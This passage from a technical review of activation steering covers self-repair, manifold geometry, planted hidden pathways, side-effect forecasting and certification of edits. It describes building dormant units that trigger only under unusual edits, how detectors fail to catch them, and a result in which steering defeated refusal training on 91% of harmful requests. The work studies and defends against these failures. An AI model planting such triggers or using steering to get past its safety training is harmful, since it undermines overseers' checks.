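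Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later neurons already oppose an earlier neuron's signal before anything is removed, rather than forming a hidden backup pathway that switches on when something breaks. Suppose one neuron contributes 1 to the output and a later neuron responds by contributing −0.4, for a total of 0.6. Removing the first neuron's signal also removes the later neuron's response, so the output falls by only 0.6. In the same way, doubling the signal would add only 0.6.

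They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. One or two neurons carried just over half of each model's preference for the right answer, and the experimenters varied the signal in those neurons. They called its strength λ, with 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one, and −1 for the signal from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. The contribution of a later component r was roughly

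E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r doesn't depend on the signal, and a negative γ_r means that the component opposes it. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

This is good evidence against a sudden backup in this task, but Ahmad and colleagues studied only one kind of question and chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood. The straight line also stopped fitting once the signal went beyond full reversal, so we can't use it to predict the effect of an edit many times larger than any natural change.

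Components with large opposing effects can also produce a small overall effect. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some of the attention heads considered for function vectors support the right answer and others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task type.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, even without an edit, layers in five of seven model families tend to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added. Scaling up the previous layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer cancelled some of the main directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half.

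Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why steering often needs very large vectors. The idea is plausible, but they scaled the layers' own outputs and didn't test steering vectors. If they are right, a vector's length at the insertion site is a poor guide to how much of it remains even one block later.

A model can also recover through the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered questions. In 3.8% of trials, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer, although the steering was still active. Four smaller models did so in less than 1% of trials.

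Much of this self-correction is probably a reaction to the off-topic text, because unsteered models given an off-topic opening also corrected themselves in 7% to 13.5% of cases. But the text after a steered model's own correction was better than we would expect if the model were only continuing on-topic text. A test that stops after the first few tokens would miss this recovery.

### Leaving the region of natural states

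Strong steering tends to make a model's output worse in general. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, explain this by assuming that natural hidden states lie in or near a limited region, and that later layers become less reliable as a state moves away from it. They measure two things at each steering strength m. Preference is the log-odds of an answer with the desired attitude over a matching answer with the opposite one. Utility is based on the total probability of the two answers, as a rough measure of whether the model can still do the task. Their model is

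D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p),

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b, and utility = β′D(m) + b′.

D, the validity of the steered state, is highest at m₀, where the line of steered states is closest to the natural region. L and p control how quickly it falls. Suppose α = 1, L = 4, p = 1 and the other constants are zero. At strengths 1, 2 and 4, validity is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, while preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Beyond strength 2, more steering makes the model less useful and weakens the desired preference.

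The curves fitted well in two models, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings. But each curve has several adjustable constants, which makes smooth data easier to fit, and Xu and colleagues assumed that a natural region exists without measuring it. So although their formula describes the trade-off well, it is only weak evidence about what causes it.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) estimated the shape of the region for some simple tasks. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the hidden states for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The days formed a loop in the right order.

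They then replaced the model's state with points on a path from one day to another, which was either a curve or a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't next to each other, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Across tasks with days, months, letters and ages, the outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer than those along the line to the outputs the model gives without any edit.

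Both paths have the same endpoints, so this advantage exists only at the points between them. Replacing Tuesday with Friday completely would give the same result either way. The advantage matters for partial steering and for any edit whose endpoint isn't a natural state.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, looking for hidden states that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The resulting paths were closer to the curve than to the straight line, which makes it less likely that the curve is just a product of their fitting method. In a task where the model learned a grid of words from its prompt, steering along the fitted surface changed the position on one axis with little effect on the other. Curved steering may therefore reduce off-target effects, at least for concepts with such a clear structure.

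Finding the right curve is still difficult. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) learned the geometry from output probabilities instead of labelled averages. The method reached the intended answer in all four tasks. Compared with an existing method, its intermediate outputs were more natural for days and months but less natural for letters and ages.

### What an affine map can follow

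Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The vector from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives a point 1.76 from the centre, far outside the circle, so one steering vector can't move every day to the next. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day is much closer than the others. This may explain the jumps that Wurgaft and colleagues saw.

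A steering matrix does better here, since rotating by a seventh of a turn moves every day to the next one. A smaller step along the circle needs a new matrix with a smaller angle, because scaling down the edit also pulls the states towards the centre. Moving each state halfway to its rotated position leaves it at 0.90 of its original distance from the centre. For a rotation of half a turn, the same procedure puts every state at the centre.

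The rotation works because a circle is symmetrical. For most curves, no affine map moves every point along the curve. In a space with enough dimensions, a matrix can send each of seven averages exactly to the next, but this doesn't keep the states around and between those averages on the curve. The task with ages has 91 possible answers, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted its curve in 64 dimensions, so an affine map generally can't even send each average exactly to the next.

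Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so an affine map can follow it closely there. This favours small edits, or a separate map for each part of the curve. But when Shih and colleagues shrank the function vectors to natural size, the vectors lost almost all their effect, so an edit small enough to stay near the curve may be too weak to steer the model.

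## Experiments with hidden pathways planted in language models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden pathways into four language models and recorded which edits relied on them. They did this because ordinary language models have no known mechanism to check an edit against. Their experiment followed a dispute about how often such pathways matter in real networks.

### A dispute over dormant directions

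The dispute was about patching, in which researchers run a model on one input and copy in part of its hidden state from another. If they copy only the component along a direction v of length one, the state h becomes

h + (p − vᵀh)v = (I − vvᵀ)h + pv,

where p is the other state's component along v. For a fixed p, this is a steering map that projects out v and adds a constant vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by gradient descent, training it until the copied component changes the output as intended.

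*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that DAS can succeed with a direction the model doesn't use. Its toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero. Suppose x is 1, and we copy the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, as if we had copied h₃. This happens because the disconnected coordinate h₁ differs between the two inputs, and copying along this direction uses that difference to change the dormant coordinate h₂, which affects the output.

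They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Mary and John were out and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Intervening along a direction that DAS found inside the layer 8 MLP reduced the logit difference between the right name and the other name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Copying the MLP's entire internal state slightly increased the logit difference. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one was not evidence that the MLP had learned anything about names.

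Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components connected through the residual stream. GPT-2's MLPs have 3,072 internal coordinates and an output of only 768, so changes within a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect the output. The researchers recommend searching in the residual stream instead. DAS found a direction there that flipped 74.8% of the answers, and the direction kept most of its effect when they removed the part that doesn't affect the attention heads that determine the name.

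Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test also rejects correct directions. In the toy network, removing the ignored part of the h₃ direction without rescaling the remaining vector cuts its effect by 80%, while the misleading direction loses only 60%. If we rescale both vectors to length one, both keep their full effect. So neither version of the test singles out the misleading direction in this network.

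Wu and colleagues also found the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers. The right name's lead over the wrong one can halve without changing the answer, as when its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% cut in the lead still matters, since several components usually share a task and three such cuts would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticised a further experiment, on factual knowledge, for overfitting, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. In the 2024 conference version, which one of the reply's authors co-wrote, Makelov, Lange and colleagues say the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

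The weak effect of patching the whole MLP isn't conclusive either. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with the state of the others. In the same GPT-2 task, patching could miss components whose importance depended on the rest of the network, or exaggerate their importance.

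Most steering maps act on the residual stream, where this problem is less likely. But the edited state can still activate a hidden pathway in a later layer.

### How far interventions move the hidden state

Grant and colleagues measured how far common interventions move hidden states from their natural distribution. They tested difference-of-means vectors, DAS, and sparse autoencoder reconstructions in Llama-based language models. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into another set. For all three methods, the edited states were further from natural states than one set of natural states was from another.

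Mixing parts of natural states can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex regions where this can't happen are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

Such a state can be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing 3 with 1 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. It can also produce the right answer in the wrong way. In one of their examples, a network outputs

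h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and decides by the sign. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so only h₃ and h₄ matter. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state to the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with an output of −1. The sign changes as intended, although h₃ and h₄ are untouched. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

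To keep edited states closer to natural ones, they add a counterfactual latent loss to DAS training:

½‖ĥ − g‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, g).

Here ĥ is the edited state and g is a natural state, or an average of several, that already has the intended property. This is a form of direct matching. In a 7-billion-parameter model, giving the loss a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the success rate. In a small synthetic classifier, training on a version of this loss alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was over 99% either way, and the learned directions worked better on new classes.

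Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. They had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, and no language model in which they knew which were which.

### Building pathways that ordinary prompts never use

Liu and Chen planted pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Every prompt had two possible answers. In the gender task, the model chose between "he" and "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that". In the agreement task, it chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". They edited the residual stream at one token to try to switch the model's answer to that of a matching prompt.

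Each planted unit reads the final token's state two or four layers after the insertion site and computes

ReLU(uᵀx − c),

where x is the normalised input to that layer's MLP and u is a fixed direction. They set c slightly above the largest value of uᵀx on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of those prompts and the model answers them as before, but an edit that pushes uᵀx above c switches the unit on. They scaled the units so that exceeding c by one natural standard deviation would typically change the lead by about 3.

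Suppose uᵀx normally lies between −2 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and c is 2.5. An edit meant to change "he" to "she" raises uᵀx to 3.5, and the planted unit adds 3 to the score for "she". If the rest of the model still scores "he" 2 higher than "she", the edit succeeds by a margin of 1, but only because of the planted unit.

Each modified model had 24 such units. Half read directions in which ordinary states vary a lot, so an edit could activate them by going too far in a familiar direction. The others read directions in which ordinary states hardly vary. Liu and Chen built four families of pathways, which differ in where the units send their output:

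- Silent pathways write directly to the residual stream.
- Hijack pathways drive an existing MLP neuron.
- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and clip each one to its normal range.

In-range pathways are the hardest to detect because no single neuron has an unusual value. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 but are never both above 0.5 on ordinary prompts. If a pathway sets both to 1, each value is within its usual range, but the combination is new.

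Liu and Chen ran every edit once with the pathways on and once with them off. They called an edit a wrong-mechanism success if it gave the intended answer only with the pathways on. They also used a looser label, pathway-dominated, for edits where the pathways supplied more than half of the intended answer's lead. For example, an edit whose lead falls from 4 to 1 when the pathways are off is pathway-dominated, but it isn't a wrong-mechanism success because it still gives the intended answer.

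### The clamping test

In an unmodified model, there is no switch to turn a hidden pathway off. Liu and Chen therefore designed a test that doesn't require knowing where the pathway is. They call its score Hidden-Pathway Contribution, and compute it in four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts, and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final token separately for each answer. The range leaves out the highest and lowest 0.1% of values.
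2. Make the edit, and note the answer and its lead.
3. Repeat the edit, but force every later neuron into its normal range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer works from the corrected output of the one before.
4. Divide the drop in the lead by the median lead on ordinary prompts. If the lead doesn't drop, the score is zero.

For example, if clamping cuts the lead from 4 to 1 and the median lead is 3, the score is 1. An edit that doesn't affect any later neuron scores zero, however far it moves the state at the site.

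Clamping neurons one at a time can't correct an unusual combination of values that are each normal. To address this, Liu and Chen tried another version that finds the 30 sets of neuron values most similar to the edited ones, drawn from ordinary prompts with the same answer. It fits a flat surface through those sets and moves the edited values onto it before clamping.

### Which tests detected the wrong mechanism

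Liu and Chen compared the tests by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the kind of measure Balogh and Jelasity used for their detector. Here it is the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a random genuine success. If two wrong-mechanism successes score 3 and 5 and two genuine ones score 1 and 4, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and a value below that means the test tends to score genuine successes higher.

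Two of the tests measured distance at the insertion site, one to the nearest ordinary state and the other to a flat surface through the 30 nearest ones (local PCA). On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and family of pathways, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. In the table, "visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed families, which can push single neurons outside their normal range.

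| Model and task | Local PCA at the site, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Local projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
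| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

On the gender task, the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to ordinary states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking edit change the answer, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger edit. Distance from ordinary states was more useful when they included failed edits and used the looser label, with local PCA scoring 0.53 to 0.84. This distance can help show whether an edit activates a pathway strongly, but it is a poor way to decide which successful edits to trust.

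The rough check for harmful shifts that Grant and colleagues had proposed was inconsistent, scoring anywhere from 0.23 to 0.87.

Clamping scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the visible families, partly because it resets a silent unit to zero, which is nearly the same as switching the pathway off. The in-range family is a fairer test, and there it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Projecting onto ordinary combinations before clamping helped in most cases, but not enough on the gender task in GPT-2 or Qwen.

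These figures are averages over many configurations, and a single run can be much less reliable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 run on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and one site-based score changed by 0.21.

### Optimised edits seek out the pathways

When Liu and Chen trained DAS with the hidden pathways present, it often used them instead of the model's own mechanism. The table gives the percentage of DAS's successes that were pathway-dominated.

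| Model | Gender, visible | Agreement, visible | Gender, in-range | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95 | 0.2–7 | 17 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 | 16 | 18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 | 6 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 | 25 | 38 |

A steering map could therefore have a high success rate while relying almost entirely on a pathway that no benchmark prompt uses. These percentages don't measure how often this happens in real models, since Liu and Chen made the pathways powerful and easy to activate. But the same risk applies to LoReFT and other steering maps trained on the output.

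Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the original models and applied it to the modified ones at 0.2 to 4 times its normal strength. On the gender task, the visible pathways still dominated 39–63% of its successes in the Pythia models and 31–60% in Qwen, so DAS didn't have to be trained on the output with pathways present for this to happen. Steering vectors can overshoot in the same way when people increase their strength.

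In a stricter test, they barred DAS from the 32 directions in which the site's states vary most and from the direction it had found in the original model. If the genuine signal lies in those directions, any success must come from elsewhere. With visible pathways, restricted DAS still switched 8–26% of the answers on the gender task, and the pathways dominated in 76–100% of these successes. On the agreement task in the Pythia models, they dominated in only 20–51%, probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

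### Models without planted pathways

The results from unmodified models were much more reassuring. Liu and Chen counted successful edits with a clamping score above 1, meaning that neurons outside their normal range supplied more than a typical lead. Such edits made up at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task for full patches, difference-of-means vectors, DAS, and DAS mixed with random directions. The highest figure for difference-of-means vectors, which are the closest to ordinary steering, was 0.2%, even though the experiment included vectors at up to five times their normal length.

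Restricted DAS often succeeded without any sign of a hidden pathway. When Liu and Chen excluded only the leading direction of variation and the DAS direction in Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded in 24–33% of cases on average, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes had a clamping score above 1. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that an unexpected direction can carry genuine information.

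Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task scoring above 1 after the same exclusions. All of these successes came from edits to the final token at layer 20 that pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range. By local PCA, these edits were 2.5 to 7 times further from ordinary states than full patches at the same token and layer, so distance would have been a useful warning in this case.

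Liu and Chen call these only candidates, partly because self-repair could distort the score if later layers react to the clamping itself.

When applied to the modified models, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence that standard edits on these tasks rarely depend on single neurons outside their normal range, but they can't rule out dependence on unusual combinations of normal values. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it could miss a pathway through attention or other positions.

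### Direct matching as a safeguard

Several methods try to make interventions safer by checking or correcting the state at the site. For instance, the software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched state when its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for natural variation in each direction, is above 2. It then labels the patch harmless if the effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output, and pernicious otherwise. A successful steering edit is supposed to have a large effect, so this rule would label any successful edit that it flags as pernicious. It would also fail to flag any edit that activates a hidden pathway while staying within the allowed distance.

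In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead corrected the state after steering. They trained a diffusion model on a billion residual-stream states to learn what natural states look like. They then added noise to the steered state and used the diffusion model to remove it, which brought the state back towards the natural distribution. In Llama models, this gave more fluent text for the same strength of steering.

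Liu and Chen didn't test whether moving a given edit closer to natural states would help. Their AUROC figures compare different edits, so they don't rule this out. In the toy network where a difference-of-means vector activates a normally inactive unit, Grant and colleagues report that projecting the edited state onto natural ones removed the false success. But fluent text or a natural-looking state doesn't show that the later layers reached the answer in the usual way.

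Without a useful Lipschitz bound, direct matching guarantees that the rest of the network works as intended only if the match is exact at every token position that later layers can read. If the match is exact at just one token, the later layers can still receive a combination of states that no prompt produces.

Matching the later layers as well was more effective in GPT-2, the only model where Liu and Chen tried it. They penalised DAS when later MLP activations left the subspace typical of the intended answer. On the gender task with visible pathways, the penalty lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%, but it cut the share of successes that were pathway-dominated from at least 98.5% to under 5%. Restricted DAS also succeeded less often with the penalty, but 92–100% of its remaining successes were still pathway-dominated.

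## Testing for off-target effects and the limits of certification

Steering one behaviour usually changes many others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this for 67 behaviours, from conciseness to refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept those that reliably changed their target behaviour, about 50 per model. They tested each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, ranging from vague requests to borderline harmful ones. Another language model scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.

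A typical steering vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of steering strengths, and the largest in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. In a small control experiment, random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. Ong and colleagues also limited the strengths to a range where the text stayed coherent, so these effects aren't just signs of a model breaking down.

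About 64% of the variance followed a single pattern, in which the model took more initiative and explained more but was less concise, or the reverse. Many side effects are therefore changes in style that a test for lost accuracy would miss.

The side effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs 18–26% of the time. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same whichever vector comes first. It explained at most 23% of the variance in the side effects. Similarity to the refusal direction also predicted the effect on refusals poorly, and a vector perpendicular to that direction can still change how often a model refuses.

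### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues tried to predict side effects without steering the model at all. They collected 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary responses and recorded the hidden states at the insertion site and four or five layers later. Ridge regression gave them a matrix W that predicts the later state from the earlier one. For each behaviour j, they also trained a linear probe with weights r_j to predict the behaviour's score from the later state. The forecast effect of a steering vector v on behaviour j is then

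r_j · Wv.

If Wv = (2, −1) and the probe for conciseness has weights (−0.5, 1), the forecast is their dot product, −2, so the model should become less concise. The forecast can be asymmetric because it uses a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other.

Among the 10% of cases with the largest forecast effects, the forecast sign was correct 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecasts were worse at ranking effects. For vectors left out of the fitting, the average rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.35–0.39. Measurement noise alone would have limited it to 0.83–0.91.

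The method doesn't predict the size of an effect in points. Knowing how strongly each behaviour tends to respond to steering was a better way to find the largest effects, but one can learn that only by steering. Ong and colleagues also left out the 21 to 30 behaviours that their probes couldn't recognise reliably. Replacing the predicted shift Wv with the real one helped only a little, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the probes. The scores are also uncertain, because one author's blind ratings agreed closely enough with the judge's on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

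These forecasts get the sign wrong in about a quarter of the clearest cases, so they are useful for deciding what to test first but can't replace the tests. They would also miss a hidden pathway, because a linear map fitted to ordinary text contains no information about units that are inactive on that text.

### Why a vector works on some prompts and not others

An average effect can hide opposite effects on different prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigates why this happens in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using difference-of-means vectors for 36 datasets of questions with two possible answers.

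Steering was more reliable when the difference between the hidden states for a question's two answers pointed in a similar direction across questions. For example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. For (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average to (1, 1), the similarity is only 0.71. Steering was also more reliable when the two sets of hidden states were better separated along the steering vector. Both the similarity and the separation are easy to compute before steering.

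Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this account, but they come from one model and don't rule out other explanations.

The same problem affects tests for side effects. If a vector makes half the answers more cautious and the other half less cautious by the same amount, the average change in caution is zero. It is safer to count the prompts on which the behaviour changed.

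### Benchmarks of capability and safety

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods in two Gemma 2 models using SteerScope, the broadest recent benchmark. Its side-effect tests cover fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness. Any activation steering method that made the model express the target concept more strongly than prompting did also had larger side effects on average. A-PSR, a strong performer, learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token. In Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average loss of 0.12 across the side-effect measures after each was rescaled by its range.

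Averaging the changes in a model's abilities allows an improvement in one to offset a loss in another. This is reasonable when choosing a method, but a map that makes a model better at mathematics and easier to jailbreak has two off-target effects, even if they average to zero.

Side effects tended to be larger when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on the same 0–2 scale, with English first and the average of the other languages second.

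| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| LoReFT | 1.21, 1.09 | 0.42, 0.57 | 0.04, 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

The difference-of-means vector had the same intended effect in both settings, but more than twice the side effects in the other languages. Testing only the intended effect in those languages would not have revealed this.

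Averages over many concepts can also hide severe failures. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards various styles while it answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Steering it to be more "educational" with an automatic method cut its accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give.

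### What a certificate has to state

Benchmarks can show that a map is harmful, but showing that it is safe requires a more precise claim. A useful certificate has four parts:

- a set of inputs, or a process for drawing them
- a quantity that should stay the same
- a tolerance, meaning how much the quantity may change and on what share of inputs
- a confidence level

For example, a certificate might state with 95% confidence that a map changes at most 0.1% of the model's decisions about whether to refuse English support requests drawn at random from a company's records. The certificate would apply only to that map, at that site and strength, in that version of the model.

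*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity, which help in choosing what to measure. Steering has general specificity if it preserves fluency and overall performance. It has control specificity if it preserves properties closely related to the target. For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. Steering has robust specificity if it still preserves those related properties when the type of input changes.

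The tests have to use the steered model, because safety results for the original don't carry over. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been through adversarial training on its hidden states. Without steering, the model complied with none of 572 harmful requests, even when the researchers forced its answer to begin with "Here", but with steering it complied with 91% of them.

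### Exact certificates from algebra

If the edit (W − I)h + b is exactly zero at every token position, the output is exactly the same as the original model's. This check needs no tolerance or confidence level, and we can run it on each prompt as the model runs, including prompts nobody has tested.

This is a good argument for conditional steering. If the switch keeps the map off for the whole response, the network is guaranteed to behave as it originally did on that prompt. The remaining uncertainty is how often the switch turns the map on when it shouldn't, which is much easier to measure than every possible side effect.

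The guarantee of unchanged behaviour no longer holds when the edit is small but nonzero, as it is for AlphaSteer on most harmless prompts. Nonzero edits in the behavioural null space, which would also leave behaviour unchanged, are too rare to be a practical alternative.

### Bounds and formal verification

Lipschitz bounds cover nonzero edits, but the ones available for deep transformers are too loose to be useful. Formal verification instead tries to prove that a particular network has some property for every input in a region. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) applied formal verification to edits, including steering, that are meant to remove one skill and preserve another.

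For networks with ReLU units, a solver that treats each unit as two cases, on or off, gives exact answers, but the number of combinations can double with every unit. For a standard transformer, bound propagation carries upper and lower limits from layer to layer. This method never certifies a false claim, but it can fail to certify a true one.

In a toy network with two inputs and no steering, the input region could expand by 0.0996 on every side before the preserved skill failed somewhere in it. Steering with a difference-of-means vector reduced this distance to 0.0908 at strength 4 and 0.0656 at strength 16. Stronger steering eventually broke the skill even within the original region. These distances are certificates of the remaining safety margin. In a small transformer, no strength of steering both removed the target skill and preserved the other.

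The largest certified model had two layers and a residual stream of 64 coordinates, and the edit blocked attention at certain positions instead of steering. The certificates covered disturbances of 0.008 to 0.010 in the token embeddings. Changing a single token moves an embedding by at least 2.94, so the certificates don't cover even a one-token change. When the embeddings could vary, the exact solver ran out of time even on a transformer with 12 coordinates.

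Uddin and colleagues also point out that the skills they studied had exact definitions, such as whether the input contains more of one symbol than another. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer, so a faster solver wouldn't be enough to certify that steering preserves harmlessness.

They also proved that no fixed, finite set of tests can certify that an edit has removed a skill everywhere in a continuous region. Suppose we test a network at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Its output could include

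ReLU(x − 0.11) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.15) + ReLU(x − 0.19),

which is zero at every test point but rises to 0.04 at x = 0.15. Subtracting 0.02 makes the output negative at every test point, as if the skill were gone, but it is still positive between 0.13 and 0.17. More tests only make the gaps smaller. The same argument works for a deterministic procedure that chooses each test using the earlier answers.

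An edit can pass many tests and still fail on another input, even in a network that nobody designed to have this problem. Among 160 small networks that Uddin and colleagues trained normally, they found three where an edit passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random ones, but the solver found an input on which the network still had the skill the edit was meant to remove.

The theorem doesn't cover random sampling, which can show that failures are rare but not that there are none. Text prompts are also finite in number, so testing them all is possible in principle, but there are far too many to do so in practice.

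### Certificates from held-out tests

Suppose we draw n prompts independently at random and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

For 3,000 prompts, the bound is 0.1%. The same formula gave Uddin and colleagues a bound of 0.00015% for one of their networks, after 2 million random inputs produced no failures.

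If we make separate claims about 50 behaviours and want 95% confidence that all of them are true, each claim needs 99.9% confidence. This raises the bound to 0.23%. A few failures raise it further:

| Failures in 3,000 prompts | Bound for one behaviour | Bound for each of 50 behaviours jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.31% |
| 3 | 0.26% | 0.43% |

The 0.1% bound covers all 50 behaviours if we decide in advance to count a prompt as a failure when any of them changes, and then see no failures on 3,000 shared prompts. The higher bounds apply when we test the behaviours on separate prompts or report each one's result separately.

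The prompts must be independent. If 3,000 prompts come from 100 templates and all versions of a template behave alike, there are only 100 independent observations and the bound is about 3%. The bound must also account for undetected failures. If the detection method misses a fifth of failures, a bound of 0.1% on detected failures becomes 0.125% on all failures.

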